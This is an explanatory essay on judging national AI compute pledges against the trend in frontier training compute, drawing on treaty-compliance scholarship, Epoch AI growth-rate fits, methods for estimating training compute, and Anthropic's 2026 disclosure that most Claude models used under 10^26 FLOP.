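# Using the growth of frontier training compute as a baseline for national AI pledges

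## What a baseline does for a pledge

In the study of international agreements, a baseline is an estimate of what a country would have done had it made no promise. Climate negotiators call it business as usual. Judging whether a government's pledge to slow or speed up AI development changed anything requires a baseline too. One candidate is the growth of training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to build an AI model. For the largest models, training compute has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010. No known agreement uses that trend as a baseline. Anyone proposing it has to draw on two bodies of research that rarely overlap, one on why states keep treaties and one on how to measure AI training.

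Suppose that at the start of 2027, the largest AI training run in an invented country, Norland, has used 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Its government pledges that no developer in the country will exceed 10^27 operations before 2030. At the end of 2029, inspectors find that the largest run used about 6 × 10^26, so Norland has kept its pledge. But before the pledge, its developers had been multiplying their largest runs by four each year. Three more years at that pace would have brought them to 6.4 × 10^26, which is also under the limit, so Norland would have kept the pledge by carrying on as before.

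The inspectors could establish with certainty whether Norland kept its pledge (compliance) without learning anything about how much the pledge changed what Norland was already going to do (depth).

### Why a good record of compliance may mean little

Political scientists debated this distinction in the 1990s. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assumed that states generally keep the treaties they sign, and acknowledged that nobody could prove this statistically. They thought that states that fell short had seldom decided to cheat. More often, the treaty's wording was ambiguous, the government lacked the money and officials to carry it out, or the promised change took years. Sanctions do little to fix these problems, while clearer rules, technical assistance and patient negotiation can help a good deal. Their critics called this view the managerial school.

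*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that states mostly comply with treaties but argues that little follows from this. States choose which treaties to sign, so the compliance record consists largely of promises that governments expected to keep. The paper gives the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the local orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds equally few mistakes in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She does not consider that her own orchestras may have switched to easier music.

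Downs and colleagues first defined a treaty's depth as the share of the benefits of perfect cooperation that it captures. Because nobody can say what an ideal treaty would achieve, they then adopted a more usable definition, the extent to which a treaty "requires states to depart from what they would have done in its absence". They expected treaties to be shallow where enforcement is weak, and used a model to show why. In it, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and each gains by cheating while the other complies. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and need longer punishments, until at a cut of about 37 percent even permanent retaliation is only just enough. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they chose. The general result, that governments unable to punish each other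 tend to sign treaties they have little reason to break, is much less sensitive to those payoffs.

Some of their evidence came from arms control. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze land-based missile launchers at the number the United States had and the number the Soviet Union had or was already building. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, close to what both sides had planned. With the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, most of the emissions cuts came before ratification.

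Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, added cases of compliance by design and compliance by accident. For most of their history, the whaling treaties set quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance looked nearly perfect. Former Soviet states met many of their environmental obligations because their economies had collapsed, which eliminated much of their pollution. Measured against any baseline that extends a past trend, that fall in pollution would wrongly appear to be an effect of the treaties. Downs and colleagues had the same problem with the deep weapons cuts at the end of the Cold War, because the arms build-up they would have extrapolated came from a political system that no longer existed.

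Chayes and Chayes gave the best reply to the charge of shallowness before Downs and colleagues made it. They argued that negotiating a treaty changes what governments take their interests to be, and that a weak first agreement can be the start of a serious one. Their example is the ozone treaties. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required no cuts. Two years later, the parties to the Montreal Protocol undertook to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons from 1986 levels by 2000, and by June 1990 they had agreed to phase them out entirely by the same date. Someone measuring depth in 1985 would have found none and would not have foreseen these commitments.

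*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) examined fifty multilateral environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Fourteen began the way the optimists recommend, with wide membership and undemanding obligations, and nearly a third of those appeared to have achieved nothing. A soft start therefore seems to achieve something more often than not, so the term "empty pledge" is too harsh, but the record is worse than the ozone story suggests. Across all fifty, deeper agreements had stronger enforcement provisions, with a correlation of 0.74. Downs called the depth scores crude, and the correlation doesn't show whether enforcement made the deep agreements work or only accompanied them. To know whether a promise has deepened, both camps need to measure how much further it goes beyond business as usual than the last one did.

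The problem is worst under pledge-and-review, the arrangement behind the Paris climate agreement of 2015. Each state writes its own commitment, reports on its progress at intervals, and answers questions from the others, usually with no penalty for falling short beyond embarrassment. Nearly every state will join on these terms, but the others do not bargain over how demanding its commitment is, as they would in an ordinary treaty negotiation. A government that fears embarrassment therefore has good reason to promise what its forecasters already expect, and reviewers who check only whether it kept its promise will judge it a complete success.

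### Training compute and the straight line

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, as the model processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation on decimal numbers. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 44,000 of these chips for twelve weeks. In practice it would take more, because chips never work at full speed throughout a run.

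A frontier model, for the purpose of measuring the trend, is one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. The growth factor is the number by which training compute multiplies each year. If it stays constant, the compute after t years is the starting figure times the growth factor raised to the power t. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(compute after t years) = log(starting compute) + t × log(growth factor)

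With Norland's figures and a growth factor of 4, whose base-10 logarithm is about 0.6, this gives:

| Start of year | Largest run (FLOP) | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 × 10^25 | 25.0 |
| 2028 | 4 × 10^25 | 25.6 |
| 2029 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 26.2 |
| 2030 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 26.8 |

The run grows by 3 × 10^25 in the first year and by 48 × 10^25 in the third, so the line bends sharply upward on ordinary graph paper. Its logarithm rises by 0.6 every year, so the points lie on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications. A growth factor of 5 would give a slightly steeper line. The line is easy to extend with a ruler, which makes the method both appealing and dangerous.

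Downs and colleagues suggested two rough substitutes when no trustworthy estimate of the counterfactual exists: conditions on the day of signing, or a projection from the yearly rate of change before it. The choice may hardly matter for something that changes slowly, but it determines whether a pledge looks meaningful when the quantity quadruples every year. Suppose Norland had set its ceiling at 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times its largest run on the day of the pledge, so a critic comparing the two would call the promise worthless. Measured against the trend, the same ceiling holds Norland to less than a sixth of what it would have reached. For a pledge to expand, comparison with the day of signing overstates the commitment instead. A promise of a tenfold larger run by 2030 would have sounded ambitious, although Norland's developers were on course for a run 64 times larger.

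A pledge's effect also depends on its end date. Norland's original ceiling of 10^27 does not constrain training before 2030, but the trend line crosses it about four months into that year. The pledge would have begun to constrain training then if the government had set a later end date.

### Why compute, and what it leaves out

Training compute works well as a baseline partly because it is a plain number. Heim and Koessler point out that an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can verify it without learning the developer's secrets, and that a developer can estimate it before training starts. Tests of what a model can do can be run only once the model exists. The record of training compute for past models is also long enough to show a trend.

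Legislators already use training compute to decide which AI developers to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, as did a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force. Developers who cross these thresholds take on duties but may carry on training. This helps a baseline because large developers now have a legal reason to count their operations. However, a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated as training compute grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group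 that tracks AI training, concludes that regulators will have to cope with the growing number of models or keep raising the threshold.

Comparing a pledge with a baseline is meaningless unless both count training compute the same way, and definitions differ. Developers first pre-train a model on a large body of text, then refine it in post-training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually adds around 1 percent. The EU's guidance also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The difference mattered little when pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of the total. But Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, reported that the compute used for reasoning training, a form of post-training, had been growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon become the larger share.

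Pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model compresses text, is another possible baseline and may well track capability more closely than compute does. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve after OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that companies pace themselves by common limits on loss and other measures. But Kaplan notes that companies rarely share such figures, and a foreign ministry has little use for a baseline that only the companies can calculate. The more serious worry is that compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, some of them at the frontier of capability, had used no more than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, read this as bad news for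 any agreement that relies on verifying compute. It means at least that a state could respect a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP and still produce leading models.

The Norland case took its facts as given, but an assessor of a real pledge has to establish them. The assessor first fits a growth factor to the published record of frontier models and finds out which figures in that record came from developers and which are outsiders' estimates. Because the record is global, the assessor then needs a rule for assigning training runs to countries, since a company with headquarters in one country may train on chips in another. The projection starts from an anchor, which is a particular model with its date and compute figure, and it has to widen into a band because a small error in the growth factor compounds every year. The assessor can compare the pledge with the band only after these steps. If the pledge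 falls outside the band, the assessor still has to check for other routes to the same capability, such as better algorithms. Before any of the states involved can see whose pledge will turn out to be empty, they have to agree on the rules, including which existing policies count as business as usual and who may revise the figures.

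## Fitting the growth rate

Norland's pledge to stay under 10^27 FLOP was empty because its developers' largest training runs were growing fourfold a year, too slowly to reach that ceiling by the start of 2030. At fivefold a year, they would have reached 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP by then without the pledge. The ceiling leaves room for a hundredfold increase over three years, so it constrains developers only if compute grows by more than a factor of about 4.6 a year, the cube root of 100. Credible estimates for the largest models fall on both sides of that number. Nearly all of them come from successive versions of one Epoch AI database, so the disagreement is mostly about which models to count and which years to cover.

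### From a list of models to a growth factor

An analyst starts with a list of models, each with a release date and a compute figure, and decides which belong in the sample. Epoch AI mainly uses two samples. Its "notable" models have more than 1,000 citations, set a record on a recognized benchmark, matter historically, or run in a widely used product. Its frontier models are those in the top ten by training compute at release, so a model that qualified in 2015 would fall far short today.

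The analyst then takes the logarithm of each compute figure and fits a straight line against release date. Five large models from the table of notable models that Epoch AI publishes are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Model (developer) | Release date, in years | Training compute (FLOP) | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020.41 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 23.49 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022.26 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 24.40 |
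| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023.20 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 25.32 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google DeepMind) | 2023.93 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 25.70 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025.52 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 26.70 |

No straight line passes through all five points. The usual method, least squares, picks the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps as small as possible. Here its slope is 0.643, and raising 10 to that power turns it back into a growth factor:

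growth factor = 10^slope = 10^0.643 ≈ 4.4

Some studies give a doubling time instead, which is 12 × log(2) / slope, or 5.6 months in this case.

Five hand-picked models can't establish the trend, and removing one changes the estimate: the growth factor is 4.9 without GPT-3 and 4.2 without PaLM. Analysts measure this sensitivity with a procedure called the bootstrap. A computer randomly draws a new list of the same length from the original list of models, allowing repeats, and fits the line again. It usually does this 500 or 1,000 times, and the 90 percent interval spans the middle 90 percent of the resulting growth factors.

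In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) applied the method to 98 models released between 2010 and early 2022. Training compute had doubled every 5.6 months, which also comes to about 4.4-fold a year. Before 2010 it had doubled only about every 20 months, which is why studies of the current trend start there. Many of the compute figures were estimates, so in each resample they also multiplied every figure by a random number between one half and two. This accounts for errors that differ from model to model, which largely cancel out, but not for an error that recent models share. If outsiders have overestimated the newest models' compute, as Kaplan reports they typically did with Anthropic's, the fitted line is too steep and its interval doesn't reflect that error.

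### How the choice of models moves the answer

Two years later, Sevilla and Roldán (2024), writing for Epoch AI, repeated the analysis with 333 notable models and selected subsets of them in several ways. All results below use data up to May 2024.

| Models | Period begins | Growth factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 | 4.1 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Top ten | 2010 | 5.3 | 4.9 to 5.7 |
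| Top ten, without two AlphaGo models | 2018 | 4.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Top ten, with them | 2018 | 3.3 | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Top ten language models | Mid-2020 | 5.0 | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest models | August 2017 | 5 | 3 to 10 |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | July 2012 | 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Meta's largest models | July 2015 | 7 | 5 to 10 |

The study labels the intervals for language models and for Meta as 90 percent in its text but 80 percent in its summary, so those two may be somewhat too narrow.

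Annual growth factors of 3.3 and 5.3 both describe the top ten models, but their intervals do not overlap. Over three years, the first multiplies compute by 36 and the second by 149. Each interval accounts for chance in which models were sampled, given the analyst's definition and starting year. It leaves out the uncertainty about whether those choices were right, which is larger.

The estimated growth rate depends much more on how a frontier model is defined than on how many top models are counted. Replacing the top ten with any cutoff from the top five to the top twenty keeps the annual growth factor since 2010 between 5.15 and 5.44. In their earlier work, Sevilla and colleagues counted models whose compute stood well above that of their contemporaries. Applied to the 2024 data, this definition gives a factor of 3.7 since 2010, compared with 5.3 for the top ten. Fitting the line only to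 models that set a new record would be simpler, but records are rare. Sevilla and colleagues found seven between 2016 and 2022, and the 95 percent interval for the doubling time ran from 2.3 to 19.3 months.

Removing the two AlphaGo models raises the recent rate from 3.3 to 4.2. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were Go-playing systems that DeepMind presented in 2017, and most of their training compute went into simulating games. In the 2022 paper's data, they stand so far above other models of their time that they make growth look faster before them and slower after. Current data support leaving them out, although it is normally bad practice to drop points because they are awkward. Epoch AI's table now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 300 times less than the 2022 paper implies and only a tenth of what Google's translation system had used a year earlier. At that size it is an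 ordinary large model of 2017, so 4.2 looks like the better estimate.

A trend fitted while one kind of model is catching up with others can also overstate later growth. Between June 2017 and May 2024, the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year, compared with 4.1-fold for notable models of all kinds since 2010. Language models had started far behind the largest game-playing and vision systems and were catching up. Growth in the top ten language models slowed to fivefold a year around the middle of 2020, about when GPT-3 brought language models level with those systems.

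The single-company figures are too imprecise to rely on heavily. Using only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, Epoch AI estimated a growth factor of 10.9, with an interval from 4 to almost 63. Spending is a possible cross-check. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a list of its research from November 2026, spending on compute is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated page of headline figures, estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance each year. Multiplying the two suggests that computing power grows about 4.5-fold a year at OpenAI and sixfold at Anthropic. These rates are similar to the fitted ones, but the spending also pays for serving customers and for experiments, so they don't establish how fast the largest training run grows.

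### Did growth slow down in 2018?

A straight line assumes one growth factor for the whole period. A kinked line allows one slope before a break date and another after it. Because it has more free parameters, the kinked line always fits past data at least as well, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the growth rate changed. Sevilla and Roldán used three methods to judge whether a change was real.

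The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges a model for its complexity:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of quantities the analyst estimates, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the observed data are if the fitted line is right. A lower score is better. The kinked line scores better only if its closer fit outweighs the penalty for the extra slope and the break date.

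To test prediction with cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into ten parts, fits the line to nine, measures its error on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. For the remaining check, the bootstrap, the analyst resamples the data repeatedly and counts how often the kinked line has the better BIC.

| Test | Notable models | Top ten | Top ten without AlphaGo |
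|---|---|---|---|
| BIC of the kinked line minus BIC of the straight line | +6 | −38 | −21 |
| Resamples in which the kinked line wins | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Squared prediction error, straight line | 3.27 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Squared prediction error, kinked line | 3.27 | 0.63 | 0.51 |

For notable models as a whole, adding a kink to the trend doesn't improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The best-fitting kink is toward faster growth after 2018, and it doesn't improve prediction. For the top ten, the BIC and the resamples strongly favor a slowdown, which Epoch AI dates to between October 2016 and August 2019 if the AlphaGo models are left out. The prediction test gives weaker support, since without AlphaGo the kink reduces the error only from 0.53 to 0.51. A slowdown probably happened, but its date and size are uncertain, and a version that also lets compute jump at the kink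 gives a recent growth rate of 4.8 instead of 4.2.

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, had already found a bend with a different definition of the frontier. He kept only models that used at least a tenth of the compute of the previous record holder. The kinked line's BIC was better than the straight line's by 32, where a difference of 5 to 10 already counts as strong evidence. By a related measure, the Akaike criterion, the odds that the straight line was better were one in fifty million. The result confirms that the bend survives another definition, but it is less conclusive than those odds suggest, because Lohn took his data from Epoch AI and any error in the database would affect both studies.

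The top ten can slow while notable models as a group appear not to, because the larger group mixes giant commercial models with small academic projects, and its points scatter so widely around the line that a modest bend would be hard to see. The two groups' growth may also have actually differed. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that before 2018 researchers used much less compute than they could have. They could increase it quickly by using more of the available chips, until runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed large clusters built for the purpose. If that is right, the growth of the early 2010s depended on unused capacity that no longer exists, and a baseline for a pledge made today should leave those years out.

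Lohn went further, concluding that rising costs and diminishing returns were already weakening the drive toward larger models. The next two years showed no further slowdown. Grok 4, released 28 months after GPT-4, used about 24 times as much compute. That is 3.9-fold growth a year, close to the slower of the kinked line's two slopes.

### Testing the rate on models already released

A growth factor that describes the past may still predict badly. One check is to stand at an earlier date, extend the line, and see where later models fell. Sevilla and Roldán started from GPT-3, with 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, and projected forward to GPT-4 in March 2023 and Gemini Ultra in December 2023. The intervals are about 2.8 and 3.5 years. At fourfold growth, the sums are:

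GPT-4: 3 × 10^23 × 4^2.8 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Gemini Ultra: 3 × 10^23 × 4^3.5 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The same calculation works for any rate. The 3.2 and 6.9 in the table below are the rates Epoch AI obtained for notable and frontier models when it used only data from before or shortly after GPT-3's release.

| Growth factor | GPT-4 (FLOP) | Gemini Ultra (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.8 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
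| 4 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| 6.9 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 25.9 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual figure | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 |

GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both land between the projections for growth of four and five times a year, and Epoch AI takes this as evidence that the range is accurate. The test is easier than it looks, because the range came from data up to May 2024, which already included both models. A forecaster in June 2020 would have had only the rates of 3.2 and 6.9. For Gemini Ultra, the high projection from those rates is almost 15 times the low one, compared with about twice for the range of four to five. The actual figure still falls inside the wider range, but a government that had signed a three-year pledge in 2020 would have had a baseline too imprecise to judge any but the most extreme promises.

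Grok 4 provides a fairer test than GPT-4 because it came out after the 2024 study, which makes the comparison a real prediction. It followed Gemini Ultra by about 1.6 years. Starting from Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP, growth of four- to fivefold a year predicts between 4.5 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26. This is a single success over a short period, and choosing a record-breaking model as the end point makes success more likely.

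An earlier extrapolation failed badly. In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez, then at OpenAI, reported that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. By 2021 actual compute had fallen far below that trend. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, calculated that staying on it would have taken a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, at a likely cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The original arithmetic was sound, since Sevilla and colleagues got a similar doubling time of 3.7 months when they fitted a line to 31 models from almost the same years. The fit described an unusual period fairly well, but the analysts could not have known from the data up to 2018 that the period was about to end.

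### The rate in late 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that frontier training compute was growing fivefold a year, which means doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate covers language models since 2020 that ranked among the five largest at release. A separate Epoch AI summary of findings gives a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. Norland's pledge stops being empty at a growth rate of 4.6-fold a year, which is well inside that interval.

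Other Epoch AI pages give slightly different numbers. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives growth of 4.8 times a year for frontier models since 2020. For notable models since 2010, one page gives 4.4 in its headline and 4.7 (interval 4.3 to 5.2) in its regression table. An Epoch AI analysis of what drives the growth finds 4.2 for frontier models of all kinds since 2018. That result barely changes if the frontier is defined as the top five, ten or fifteen models, or if the start year is 2017 or 2019. The higher figure for language models may partly reflect the end of their catch-up with the frontier, the date of which is uncertain and could be as late as 2021.

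The headline figure may also rest on older data than its date suggests. Epoch AI says that compute among these models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. That would take 5.7 years at fivefold a year, which suggests that the data end around late 2025. Epoch AI's summary of findings, which links to survey data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release. Developers may have completed a run that large without disclosing it, or growth in the largest run may have slowed. The present data don't show which. Epoch AI expects longer training runs, one source of past growth, to stop contributing around 2027.

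### Matching the rate to the pledge

For a ceiling on the largest training run, the sensible growth rates are 4.2, from the top ten since 2018, and 5, from the leading language models since 2020. A careful assessor would report the result for both. The 5.3 for the top ten since 2010 is harder to defend because it includes the fast years before the slowdown. A government that has promised a ceiling will prefer it, since a steeper baseline makes any ceiling look more demanding, while one that has promised to expand will prefer 3.3 for the opposite reason.

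The rate for notable models, between 4.1 and 4.7, fits a pledge about a country's AI research in general, such as a promise that publicly funded models will keep pace with the field. Neither this rate nor the frontier rate suits a country whose developers are far behind. Language models grew almost twice as fast as the frontier while they were catching up, and a latecomer with money and access to chips might do the same. Measured against the frontier rate, that ordinary catch-up could look like a result of the pledge. For a pledge that binds a single company, the rate for the whole frontier is a safer starting point than the company's own record, which is usually too short.

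Promises about chips and data centers need a different series. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, half the rate for training compute. A government that promises to double its yearly purchases of computing power every year is therefore promising slower growth than that of the world market. For a promise about the size of a country's largest data center, the nearest trend is the size of the world's largest, which Epoch AI finds has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. A limit on the number of chips in one training run calls for a much lower figure, because that number has grown only about 1.7-fold a year since 2018. Faster chips and longer runs supplied the rest of the growth in training compute.

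## Checking which compute figures are known and which are guesses

The growth factors of 4.2 and 5 are no more reliable than the compute figures behind them, and the developers of frontier models rarely publish those figures. When a paper gives a model's training compute, Epoch AI copies the figure into its database of more than 3,700 models. Otherwise its researchers estimate the figure or leave the entry blank. An assessor has to know how they make these estimates before deciding how much to trust a trend line fitted to them.

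### Counting operations from the model and its data

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a pass through the model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about 4 more. This gives a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

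If the developer goes through the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how it fills in the database, uses the example of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The model had 213 million parameters, and its developers trained it for 300,000 steps on 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens:

6 × 2.13 × 10^8 × 7.5 × 10^9 ≈ 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP

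A longer, layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10^18. The short formula overshoots because about 60 million of the parameters are in tables that turn words into numbers, and looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic. These tables make up a much smaller share of large models, so the formula is more accurate for them.

The method needs the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, and frontier developers usually keep both secret. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so the formula should count only the parameters that are active for a given token. For example, a hypothetical model with 800 billion parameters, 100 billion of them active, trained on 10 trillion tokens would require 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An outsider who knew the total parameter count but not the active count would get 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP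 and wrongly conclude that the model was above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

### Counting operations from the chips

Outsiders sometimes know more about the hardware than about the model. They can then use another formula:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. In large training runs it is typically 30 to 50 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip, or the equivalent spread over many chips. A V100 can perform up to 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. With an assumed utilization of 30 percent, Epoch AI got:

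2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50 percent the answer would be 1.35 × 10^22. Epoch AI also had to guess how precisely the chips stored each number, because chips run faster with shorter, less precise numbers. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the developers reported that one chip ran for a week but not which number format it used, so the estimate is uncertain by up to a factor of four. Because this method usually needs such assumptions, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model and its data when it can.

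For a frontier model, the number of chips and the length of the run are often guesses too, and a company's total resources are a poor guide to either. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40 percent utilization, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or less than 2 percent of that quarter's spending. The rest could have paid for a much larger run, or for experiments and serving customers.

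When too little is known about both the model and the hardware, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from test scores. It fits curves relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses them to estimate how much compute the new model's scores would have required. This method overestimates compute for developers with better methods, because they reach the same scores with less. Epoch AI tries to reduce this error by comparing models of similar efficiency. It also warns against using these figures to study how compute affects test scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

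### Training that the formulas miss

Both formulas work best for one long run on a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, and training reinforces the ones that earned good grades. Generating an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about 6, but outsiders rarely know how many attempts there were. For R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-authors estimated that reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Grading may also require large reward models, whose compute the usual totals leave out.

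Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, raises a similar problem. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write text for its phi-4 model, which took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4. The EU's guidance counts compute used to generate synthetic data, while Epoch AI's estimates exclude it.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Counting only the student's compute greatly understates how much was needed to produce the model. But adding the teacher's compute to every student's total would count the same training run several times.

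For a baseline, applying the same rule to every year matters more than which of these rules an assessor chooses. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data took up a small share of compute in 2020 and a much larger one by 2026, so a series that omits them makes growth look slower than it was. Epoch AI's own descriptions differ on what to count. Its guide records fine-tuning in a separate column, while its article with the DeepMind writers describes a total that includes post-training.

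### The record in December 2026

Epoch AI labels its entries by confidence. It gives a 90 percent probability that a "confident" figure is within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The widely quoted warning that estimates can be off by a factor of 30 therefore applies to the speculative category. GPT-4 is in that category because Epoch AI had only secondhand reports of its hardware and training time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, with a range of about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. GPT-4 is therefore a weak test of projections from GPT-3, since growth rates as different as 3.2 and 6.9 both give results well within that range.

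Missing figures are a bigger problem for recent years. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, 2026), an article for the research site Our World in Data, charts notable models since 1950, and most of the points are indirect estimates. Half of the models are not on the chart because researchers could not produce even a rough figure (Ritchie, 2026, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*). The missing models are mostly frontier ones. On Ritchie's timeline of leading models, none has a figure from its developer, and almost none from the past year has even an estimate.

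These gaps also affect which models count as frontier models. A model with no compute figure can't be counted among the ten largest, so a smaller model takes its place and lowers the end of the trend line. The effect could be large if the missing models include the largest ones, but nobody outside the companies can tell how large.

Bachler and Ritchie want companies to publish the figures, which the companies already have. A reader commenting on Ritchie's post objected that companies would count in different ways. The objection is a good reason to make companies state what they include, but it hardly justifies withholding the figures.

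The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 cannot supply the missing compute figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. More compute and better methods both lower loss, and the curve alone does not show how much each contributed.

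### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, which gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that many of the models had used considerably less and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, made the same points on X and, according to backslashN, clarified that the 10^26 limit includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

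The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, reported why McCandlish broke with the industry's usual secrecy. He acknowledged that disclosure would help competitors but thought the public's interest in knowing was more important. Anthropic had supported California's 10^26 threshold as a starting point, and since June 2026 it had recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently, although it cannot see their figures. 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, pointed out that the disclosure also matters in New York, whose RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold.

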